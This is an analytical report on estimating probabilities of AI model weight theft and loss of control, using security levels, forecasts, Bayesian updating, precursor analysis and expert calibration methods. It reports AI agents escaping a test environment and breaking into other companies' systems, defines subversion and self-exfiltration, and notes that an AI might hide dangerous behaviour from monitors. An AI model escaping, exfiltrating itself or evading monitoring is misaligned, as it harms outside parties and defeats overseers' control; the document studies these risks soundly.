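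Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude language models, and suggest combining them with human oversight. They also expect policymakers to trust human judgement more, even where language models do as well or better. But checking a language model against people only works if the people roughly agree with each other. The two groups in the malware pilot ended up 34 points apart on the hardest exercise, so a language model could easily understate the risk by ten points without anyone noticing.

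## What evidence can anchor the probabilities of weight theft and loss of control

Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts did well when they could see how similar AI agents had performed, and human experts also need a starting point. For weight theft, there are ratings of how well companies guard their models, one or two old leaks, and a few workshop polls. For loss of control, there are the incidents of 2026 and some test results. An analyst can't copy any of this directly into a transition table, but some of it rules out certain values and some shows where the real uncertainty lies.

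### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND (2024), the research organisation where Delphi began. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale starts with the attackers, in five classes that RAND calls operational capacities. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

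| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institutions, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
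| 5 | Leading state institutions, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Class 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have little money but already have access.

A system is at security level 3 (SL3) if it can "likely thwart" class 3 attackers, and the lower levels are defined the same way. An SL4 system should likely stop most class 4 operations. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations, and it wrote in 2024 that this was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since proposed a first version of the requirements, but that doesn't mean any company meets them.

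RAND comes closer to probabilities than "likely" and "most" in its expert scores, which rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each class of attacker. But the scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only level 1 protection. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more attacks. We can therefore infer little from a high score about the chance of stealing a frontier model from a company that is trying to protect it.

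The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Averaging these views gives a moderate number that few of the experts would agree with.

### Attempts, successes and detection

To get from a security level to a transition probability, the analyst also needs to know how often people try. If attackers of class c make μ(c) attempts a year and each succeeds with probability s(c), the hazard rate of theft is

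λ = Σ μ(c) · s(c)

where the sum runs over the classes, and the chance of a theft within a quarter is 1 − e^(−λ/4). The numbers below are invented so that the total for SL3 matches the 3% a quarter in the five-state example. They leave out classes 1 and 2, which should almost never succeed against SL3.

| Attacker class | Attempts per year | Success at SL3 | Thefts per year at SL3 | Success at SL4 | Thefts per year at SL4 |
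|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.060 | 5% | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 60% | 0.012 | 40% | 0.008 |
| Total | | | 0.122 | | 0.028 |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the quarterly chance of theft from 3.0% to 0.7% if the number of attempts stays the same. But if the company's next model is so valuable that class 5 attackers try once every two years instead of once every fifty, the quarterly chance at SL4 is 5.4%, higher than before the company improved its security. An expert who gives one number for theft has to weigh changes in both security and the frequency of attempts, and it is probably easier to ask about them separately.

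Hardly anyone outside the AI companies and intelligence agencies has data on attempts to steal model weights. RAND writes that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. These figures cover every kind of target, and nobody has published how many operations targeted model weights. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that in autumn 2026 the congressman Ro Khanna asked five American AI companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Full answers would help a lot, but they could cover only the attempts the companies noticed.

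Detection also changes what happens after a theft, though not the chance of the theft itself. RAND points out that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The five-state example assumes that a theft doubles the quarterly chance of reaching Safe, perhaps because it prompts governments to act. But governments can't respond to a theft that nobody notices. If half of all thefts are never noticed, and the quarterly chance of reaching Safe after those stays at the ordinary 2%, the eventual risk of catastrophe from Normal rises from 20.6% to 23.8%.

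### The AI 2027 security forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made RAND's scale more precise. A company reaches "weights security level" 3 if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by a class 3 attacker to steal its best model's weights in under two months. The other four levels are defined the same way, each with a different class of attacker.

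A 95% chance sounds safe, but there is room for six two-month attempts in a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

At this level of protection, the five-state example's 3% a quarter corresponds to about 2.4 attempts a year.

The yearly chance of 26% depends on the assumption that the six attempts are independent. The 5% could instead mean that one company in twenty has a hole in its defences that any attacker of that class would find. Six attempts would then be no more dangerous than one, and the yearly chance would be 5%. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, because different attackers look for the same holes, but they also learn from failures while the defenders repair what they find. An analyst who knows only the security level can't determine where in that range it falls.

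The two-month limit also excludes slow thefts, although a class 4 operation can last a year. (Dean's figures for December 2026 don't quite fit the limit either. They combine a model of 8 terabytes with a required copying speed of 2.5 terabytes a month, which would take more than three months.)

Dean partly relied on anonymous polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% who agreed is a share of participants, not a probability of theft, since someone who thought the chance was 55% and someone who thought it was 95% could both have agreed. With a constant hazard, those two beliefs imply a 3.8% and a 13.6% chance of theft each quarter. Both figures cover theft from any American company, so the chance for one particular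 company would be lower.

A second poll, in January 2025, is one of the few sources with a number for detection. Ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. Dean adjusted this up slightly because of the circumstances in the scenario, and in the story the government does find out within a month. A scenario can follow only one course of events, so the story presents a roughly even chance as a definite outcome.

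In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027, which is still in the future as of early December 2026. Dean also gives no probability for this theft, so nobody will be able to score it as they could a forecast like "40% by March".

Press reports already allow a rough check of the predicted security levels. Dean expected the leading American company to be at level 2 in December 2025 and at level 3 in December 2026. In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters, whose summary appears in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not verify the report. Mehta (2026) retells it in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* but puts both companies below level 3, omitting the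 possibility that they had reached it.

If the original report is right, Dean's forecast of the security level was accurate or slightly optimistic. The comparison is loose because RAND's level 3 doesn't specify a 95% probability. But a company at level 3 isn't protected against states, so the report also supports the premise behind the predicted theft. The report is weak evidence that a theft will happen, since it concerns only s, not μ.

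### What an empty record can show

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Alper wrote in 2026 that there were few known cases of weight theft. No confirmed theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have become public by early December 2026.

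A broader definition of theft covers many more cases. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This mostly means *distillation*, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* notes that two senior American officials have called the practice "stealing", and RAND includes it in its list of attacks. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a group that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos without permission, but apparently didn't take the weights. A rival could also steal the ideas behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider much harder to protect than weights because ideas can leak in a conversation.

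All of these could help a rival and may belong in an MDP, but none gives the rival a copy of the original weights, which is what counts as theft in the experts' question. An analyst could count many thefts from the leading companies or none, depending on the definition.

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies have each operated for four years without a theft. That makes 20 company-years with no events. The usual upper bound is the annual probability p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

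(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 13.9%

The record is therefore compatible with annual rates of 0.1%, 11.5% (the five-state example's 3% a quarter) and, just barely, 14%. The data can rule out a rate of one theft every two years, but few people believed the rate was that high.

The bound also assumes that the public learns of every theft. If it learns of only half, the chance of a publicly known theft is p/2, and the bound doubles to 27.8%. If it learns of fewer than about 14%, there is no upper bound, because the public record would have at least a 5% chance of being clean even if thieves robbed every company every year. Such a low rate is plausible given what RAND heard about state attacks.

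Waiting for more data won't help much. Bringing the upper bound below 1% a year would take about 300 company-years without an incident, or sixty years for five companies, assuming every incident would be detected.

There are few public forecasts on the subject. In early September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% probability to *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, a question about whether AI agents had copied OpenAI's weights out of the company in July 2026. The 7% is the probability that the agents took the weights and that someone confirms it before the end of the year. If a real case had an even chance of confirmation by then, the forecast would imply a probability of about 14% that the agents took the weights. Such a case would also count as loss of control, because the company's own AI systems would have taken them.

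### Three degrees of lost control

The definition matters even more for loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how governments and researchers use the term and found no agreed meaning. They then plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), with economic damage as a proxy for both. From this they derived three degrees, which correspond to different parts of the five-state example:

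| Degree | Definition | Place in the five-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | The process stays in Normal |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | A move from Normal to Loss of control |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | A move to Catastrophe |

The placement in the last column is approximate, and Stix and colleagues say the boundaries between their degrees are too. But "the probability of loss of control" could clearly refer to any of the three rows. The definition in a bill introduced in the US Senate covers an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which would include many deviations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people can regain control, while the *International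 AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear way to do so. An expert could, without contradiction, put the probability for the next quarter at nearly 100% under the Senate bill's definition and far less than 1% under the *Report*'s.

Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities. Dean does, with definitions that depend on who controls the computers. In *partial subversion*, an AI runs unmonitored work on some of its developer's computers, and people can't regain control without shutting them down entirely. In *full subversion*, it controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it off, so that people would have to intervene physically. *Self-exfiltration* means that it copies itself to storage outside the places where its overseers meant it to stay. For the leading company's best model, Dean estimated the following chances of success:

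| Date | Partial subversion | Full subversion | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 80% | 50% | 30% |

These definitions pass the clarity test better than most because an investigator could check the computers afterwards. But the figures describe whether an AI would succeed, and a transition probability also depends on whether it would try. The three events are also not necessarily harmful in themselves. An AI that secretly controls some servers has caused at most a deviation until it uses them.

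The rapid rise over 2027 comes mainly from the scenario's assumption that AI systems become superhuman hackers that year. An analyst who expects slower progress can't use the last row without changing its date.

### What happened in 2026

O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to DW, OpenAI said the models involved included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

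Other companies soon reported similar incidents. Mehammer (2026) reports in *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* that a Meta model entered another company's systems and made changes there. Alper notes that by the time of Khanna's letters, Anthropic had also reported that its agents had broken into outside systems, and Google had observed similar behaviour.

Nothing in these reports suggests damage on a national scale, so the incidents were probably deviations in Apollo's sense, but they would count as loss of control under the Senate bill's definition. In the five-state example, the process would have stayed in Normal throughout, so there would still be no observed moves to Loss of control.

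Even counting the incidents is difficult. The July attack could count as one event or as 700. For estimating a rate, it is much closer to one, because the agents worked together and whatever led one to join probably influenced the others. No one knows how many comparable tests ended without incident. Dividing incidents by the number of companies or months would give a rate, but that rate would depend on how much testing the companies did as well as on how the AI systems behaved.

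A test with a known number of runs avoids that problem. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 4% to 15%, which is far more precise than any available estimate for weight theft.

### From a test rate to a transition probability

It would still be a serious mistake to enter 8.2% in the row for Normal. That is the chance of some unsanctioned action in one run of one test, while the model needs the chance that the world enters Loss of control within a quarter. To get from one to the other, an analyst would need several more quantities. With a constant rate, the expected number of losses of control per quarter is

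n · e · r · m · v

where n is the number of runs in actual use and r is the rate in the test. The *exposure* e is the share of real runs that offer an opportunity like the one in the test, m is the chance that the safeguards in use fail to stop the action, and v is the chance that an action they miss is severe enough to count.

Suppose there are 100 million runs a quarter. One in 10,000 resembles the test, the safeguards miss 5% of unsanctioned actions, and one missed action in a thousand leads to Bounded loss of control. Apart from the test rate, all of these numbers are invented. The expected number is

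100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.082 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.041

and the probability of at least one such event is about 4%. Using 4% or 15% for the test rate instead of 8.2% would change this to about 2% or 7%.

The other factors, e, m and v, matter much more. If each is ten times smaller, the probability falls to 0.004%. If e and v are each ten times larger and m is 50%, it is almost 100%. Nobody has good enough evidence to estimate all three to within a factor of ten. Measuring how often the safeguards that companies actually use catch such actions would therefore be more useful than running the same test another thousand times, which would refine the factor whose uncertainty matters least.

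It is also unclear whether 8.2% is too high or too low for ordinary use, and the answer may change with the next model. The figure could be too high because test designers often create situations in which misbehaviour is likely, as they would otherwise need a huge number of runs to see any. They may also remove safeguards that ordinary users would have. But a system might behave better when it recognises a test, and real users may give it more access than a tester would dare to, so the figure could also be too low.

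The formula also treats real runs as independent. If one flaw in a widely used model causes all the dangerous actions, they will tend to occur together. Most quarters will then have none and a few will have many, so for the same expected number, the chance of at least one in a quarter is lower than the formula gives.

The table's row for Loss of control needs the chance of regaining control per quarter, and the test provides no evidence about that. The 2026 incidents provide a little, since people did stop them. But how quickly a company stops agents that have broken into somebody's servers may be very weak evidence of how quickly it could stop a system that had done great damage and was resisting.

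### Updating an estimate as events occur

Weak evidence can still move an estimate by a sensible amount. *Bayesian updating* starts from a *prior*, a distribution that represents what somebody believed beforehand, and makes each value more or less probable depending on how well it predicted what happened. The Beta distribution makes this easy. If the prior for a quarterly probability is Beta(α, β), and an event then occurs in k of n quarters, the updated distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean

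(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The expert who was asked about theft in the previous section ended up with α = 2 and β = 33.3, which has a mean of 5.7% a quarter. Suppose that she believes this of each of five similar companies, and that a year then passes. That adds 20 company-quarters:

| What happens in the year | Mean if people notice every theft | Mean if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| No known theft | 3.6% | 4.4% |
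| One known theft | 5.4% | 6.6% |

If half of all thefts go unnoticed, a year with no detected thefts lowers her estimate less, and a detected theft raises it more because others may have gone unnoticed. Every value in the table is between 3.6% and 6.6%, so a year of observation changes her estimate by less than a factor of two.

The expert should update her 5.7% only on evidence she didn't have when she gave it. An expert who answers in December 2026 has presumably heard that there are no confirmed thefts from the leading companies and taken it into account. Entering that record into the formula afterwards would count it twice and make the estimated probability of theft too low.

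### Learning from near misses

Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to learn from. Core meltdowns are so rare that counting them gives almost no information about a particular plant. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied *precursors*, events that could have been the first steps of a serious accident. If a plant's backup generators fail to start, for example, an analyst treats them as failed in the plant's event tree and calculates the chance that core damage would have followed. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

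The accident rate is then roughly the sum, over all kinds of precursor, of

(precursors per year) × (chance that one leads to an accident)

Precursors are common enough to estimate the first factor from data. The second comes from the event tree, which uses data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail.

An MDP can use AI incidents in the same way. The precursor might be an AI agent breaking into an outside system, and the accident a move to Loss of control. Suppose two analysts each expect one such break-in a year, but give that estimate only as much weight as one year of data. If four break-ins then occur in one year, and people contain all four, both analysts raise their estimate to (1 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 a year.

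The optimist and the pessimist started with different estimates of the second factor, the chance that a break-in leads to loss of control. The optimist put it at 1 in 500, with the prior Beta(1, 499). Four contained incidents barely change her estimate, but her expected number of losses of control rises from 0.002 to 0.005 a year. The pessimist put it at 50%, with the very uncertain prior Beta(1, 1). The same four incidents lower his estimate to 1 in 6, and his expected number falls from 0.50 to 0.42 a year.

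The same four incidents should therefore worry the optimist more and the pessimist less. Frequent break-ins are bad news and containing them is good news, which may partly explain why people draw such different lessons from a year like 2026. Which matters more depends on what someone expected beforehand, so an analyst should record how often experts expect break-ins to happen and to be contained before the next incident.

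### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Precursor analysis removes less guesswork for AI than for nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers know in detail how a reactor works, and they can test a pump on its own. Nobody has a comparably detailed event tree for how a break-in by AI agents would grow into something people couldn't contain, so the pessimist and the optimist can't use one to settle their disagreement. Experts have to estimate the probability of that escalation instead.

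Reactors also stay much the same for decades. The record of a valve failure is still useful ten years later because similar valves are still in operation. AI companies replace their best models within months, and the new ones differ in ability, behaviour and what people allow them to do. Companies also change their safeguards after an incident. A count of incidents from last year therefore describes systems that may no longer be in use.

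One remedy is to discount older evidence. If its relevance halves every six months, the 20 company-years without a known theft count as about 4.3, and the upper bound on the annual chance of theft rises from 14% to about 50%, even assuming that every theft is noticed. The half-life is another judgement, but using the full 20 years assumes that nothing relevant has changed since the first of them.

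Unlike a reactor's pumps and valves, thieves and AI systems may also respond to the people monitoring them. Thieves choose the weakest point and change their methods after a failure. An AI system that recognised what its developers were monitoring could avoid causing precursor incidents while remaining just as dangerous. A fall in the number of incidents might then mean that the systems had become safer, or only that they had become better at hiding dangerous behaviour. Engineers rarely have to consider the second explanation for reactors.

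Changes in reporting also weaken this evidence. American nuclear plants have long had to report certain failures, so a change in the count usually reflects a change at the plants. AI companies have only recently started to report incidents like those of 2026, and California's Senate Bill 53 now includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report. If the count rises over the next few years, better reporting could explain some or all of the increase. An analyst can allow for this by treating the share of incidents that companies report as another uncertain quantity, as with unnoticed thefts.

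An MDP with separate states for different levels of capability would solve part of the problem, because the analyst could assign each incident to the level at which it happened. The evidence for each level would never go out of date, but nearly all of it would concern levels that the best systems had already passed. The next level would have no incidents to count, so the analyst would have to ask experts how much more dangerous it is than the last.

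## Testing whether the experts are calibrated

Most of the numbers in an MDP of AI catastrophe will come from experts, so an analyst should check how good they are at giving probabilities. This is easy for weather forecasters, because each forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. Weight theft and loss of control are so rare that a direct check could take decades, and for some transitions no check is possible. Analysts can instead test experts on other questions and hope that the results also apply to these transitions.

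### Reliability tables

The simplest test is to group a forecaster's past forecasts by the probability she gave, then count how often the events happened. Suppose the record looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Probability she gave | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 50% | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% |

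She is well calibrated for mid-range probabilities but overconfident near 0 and 1. Events she considered very unlikely happened three times as often as she predicted.

The 1% row matters most for a model of catastrophe, and it also needs the most data. With only 20 forecasts instead of 400, the most likely result would be no events, whether the true probability was 1% (an 82% chance of no events) or 3% (a 54% chance).

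A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who answered "20%" to all 800 questions would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since 159 of the events happened, but would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, and rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare the two best-known proper rules. If f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened,

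Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

logarithmic score = ln f, from 0 (best) down to −∞

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a theft this quarter at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Their scores would be:

| | Expert who said 0.1% | Expert who said 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no theft | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Brier score, theft | 1.996 | 1.960 |
| Logarithmic score, no theft | −0.001 | −0.010 |
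| Logarithmic score, theft | −6.9 | −4.6 |

If the true probability is 1%, the expert who said 0.1% gets a Brier score that is worse by an average of 0.00016 per question than if they had said 1%. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds an average penalty of 0.02, over a hundred times as much. An analyst who adds up Brier scores over a mixed set of questions will therefore barely notice that an expert is wrong by a factor of ten about rare events. On the logarithmic score, the penalties for the same two mistakes are much closer, at 0.014 and 0.020.

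*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on relative ones. For an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1%, the Brier score rates forecasts of 0% and 0.2% as equally good. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example, in which an event has a true probability of 10% and the Brier score favours a forecaster who says it is impossible over one who says 25%.

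The logarithmic score gives minus infinity to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Karger and colleagues think this suits existential risk, although it also means that one careless zero outweighs any number of good forecasts.

Some researchers would penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues disagree, because this would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They think the harm from each kind of mistake should be considered only after the forecasts are in. An MDP can account for that harm through its rewards, which already specify how bad a catastrophe is.

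Under any scoring rule, the expert who said 1% cannot score better than the expert who said 0.1% until a theft happens. Five companies give 20 company-quarters a year, and even if she is right, there is an 82% chance of no theft in that time. The expert who said 0.1% would then have the better score under both rules. It takes 69 company-quarters, or about three and a half years, before she is more likely than not to be ahead.

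### How long a direct test would take

Statisticians can work out how much data it takes to tell two probabilities p and q apart. Suppose the test should wrongly reject p no more than 5% of the time, and should detect q, the higher value, 80% of the time if it is the true one. The usual approximation for the number of independent observations is

n = [1.645 · √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 · √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

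For quarterly theft probabilities of 1% and 2%, this gives about 790 company-quarters, or 40 years with five companies. Over that time, we would expect about 8 thefts at 1% and 16 at 2%. If companies notice only half of all thefts, the test takes about 1,600 company-quarters, and it would take even longer if some thefts share a cause.

Forecasts of common events are much easier to test. Telling a 25% quarterly chance from a 50% one takes only about 21 company-quarters of data. Break-ins by AI agents might be common enough to test forecasts this way, which is a good reason to ask experts about precursors as well as accidents.

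Large disagreements are also easier to settle. If one expert puts the chance of a theft at 0.1% a quarter and another puts it at 10%, the chance of seeing a theft within 16 company-quarters is under 2% if the first is right and 81% if the second is. A year of good records could therefore expose an expert who is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but an error of a factor of two could go undetected for an expert's whole career.

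### Forecasts that nobody can score

The five-state example has eight transition probabilities under the developer's ordinary policy. Five of them are for transitions out of Weights stolen or Loss of control, and no leading company is confirmed to have entered either state. If an expert says that 30% of such episodes would end in recovery within a quarter, we can't score that estimate until some episodes have occurred.

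These unscored numbers matter a great deal, because the whole eventual risk of 20.6% passes through Weights stolen and Loss of control.

Similarly, if a developer strengthens its security, an analyst can score the probabilities experts gave for what would happen after that choice, but not those they gave for what would happen if the developer carried on as before. The analyst could compare companies that made different choices, but this could mislead because companies that choose more security may do so because more people are trying to steal from them.

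### Cooke's classical model

If the important questions have no answers yet, the analyst can test the experts on others that do. The mathematician Roger Cooke built a method on this idea, the *classical model*, which analysts have since used for volcanoes, ice sheets, food-borne disease and other subjects. Experts first answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For weight theft, a seed question might be how many newly exploited software flaws a government agency listed last quarter.

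For each seed question, the expert gives three values. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions.

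The *calibration score* measures how well they do. With N seed questions, let p be the stated probability of an interval and s the share of true answers that fell into it. The analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ s · ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For two invented experts and ten seed questions:

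| | Lowest 5% | Next 45% | Next 45% | Highest 5% | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

Expert B's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers and contained four.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges every time, so there is also an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that covers the true answer and everything the experts said, and extends it by 10% on each side. If r is the share of this whole range that one of the expert's four intervals takes up, the score for the question is

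Σ p · ln(p / r)

and the analyst averages it over all questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert whose three values are 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. With 20, 30 and 40, a range half as wide, the score is 1.16.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination of experts the best score on the seed questions. If Expert A has an information score of 0.58 and Expert B has 1.16, the products are 0.48 and 0.002, so A gets over 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. This is fairly typical. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that calibration scores within a small panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores differ much less.

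Colson and Cooke prefer the name "statistical accuracy" because engineers may take "calibration" to mean adjusting the experts' answers. They also explain that Cooke doesn't just add up Brier scores because someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although the first result shows that the forecast was badly wrong.

### Ten questions are not many

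The studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 seed questions. This is enough to expose someone like Expert B, but milder overconfidence can go undetected. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of capturing at least eight answers out of ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a similar criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

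Seed questions can also be too similar. The calibration score assumes that they are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If something unexpected moves all the answers at once, even a calibrated expert will miss them together. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated this and found that a test meant to fail 5% of calibrated experts could fail up to 68%. In three real social science studies, his baseline estimates imply that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

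Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions. This would be a serious problem for AI, because most of the obvious seed questions, such as those about future benchmark results and revenues, depend on how fast AI progresses overall. An expert who misjudges that speed will be wrong in the same direction on nearly every question. The analyst would learn that the expert misjudged the speed, but very little about how good the expert's ranges are in general.

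### Whether good scores carry over

The classical model is worth using only if people who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions the study is meant to answer. Experts do differ in calibration. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05.

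Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They created artificial experts by shuffling the panel members' answers to each question, which removes any consistent differences in skill. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce this in two or three studies. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

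To see whether the weights help with new questions, Colson and Cooke calculated them from 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the work.

Earlier results were mixed. Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against his method, because it lowers the weight of experts who did well on that question and then tests the combined forecast on it.

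Performance weighting's advantage comes from its narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, worse than the 0.54 for equal weighting, but it made up for this by being more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile. It is less clearly worthwhile for a model of catastrophe, because much of the expected risk can lie in the upper tail of a distribution, which too narrow a range leaves out.

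An individual expert's weight can also be unstable. In one study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one split of the seed questions, and for seven of them the weight varied between 0 and 1 depending on which questions the analyst used. As Cooke and colleagues say, the tests support the method in general, not the weights in a particular study.

All of this compares seed questions with other seed questions. Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the questions they consulted the experts about. Seed questions about cyberattacks are fairly close to the questions about theft, but it is hard to think of any seed question that tests whether someone can judge how an episode of lost control would end.

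### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest record of scored forecasts by people who also gave probabilities of human extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They forecast alone, then worked in teams and revised their answers over four stages. They explained their forecasts in writing, and the institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

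The AI experts and the superforecasters never came to agree about AI. According to Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Nobody can score those answers for decades, but an analyst can check whether they are consistent. Among the AI experts who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The survey asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, and their median answer was 6%. Anyone who believed both numbers would have to give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most one in three, because 6% times that probability cannot exceed 2%. The check is rough, since the two medians may come from different people and the two questions defined extinction slightly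 differently. It can find contradictions, but it cannot show that consistent forecasts are correct.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
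| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

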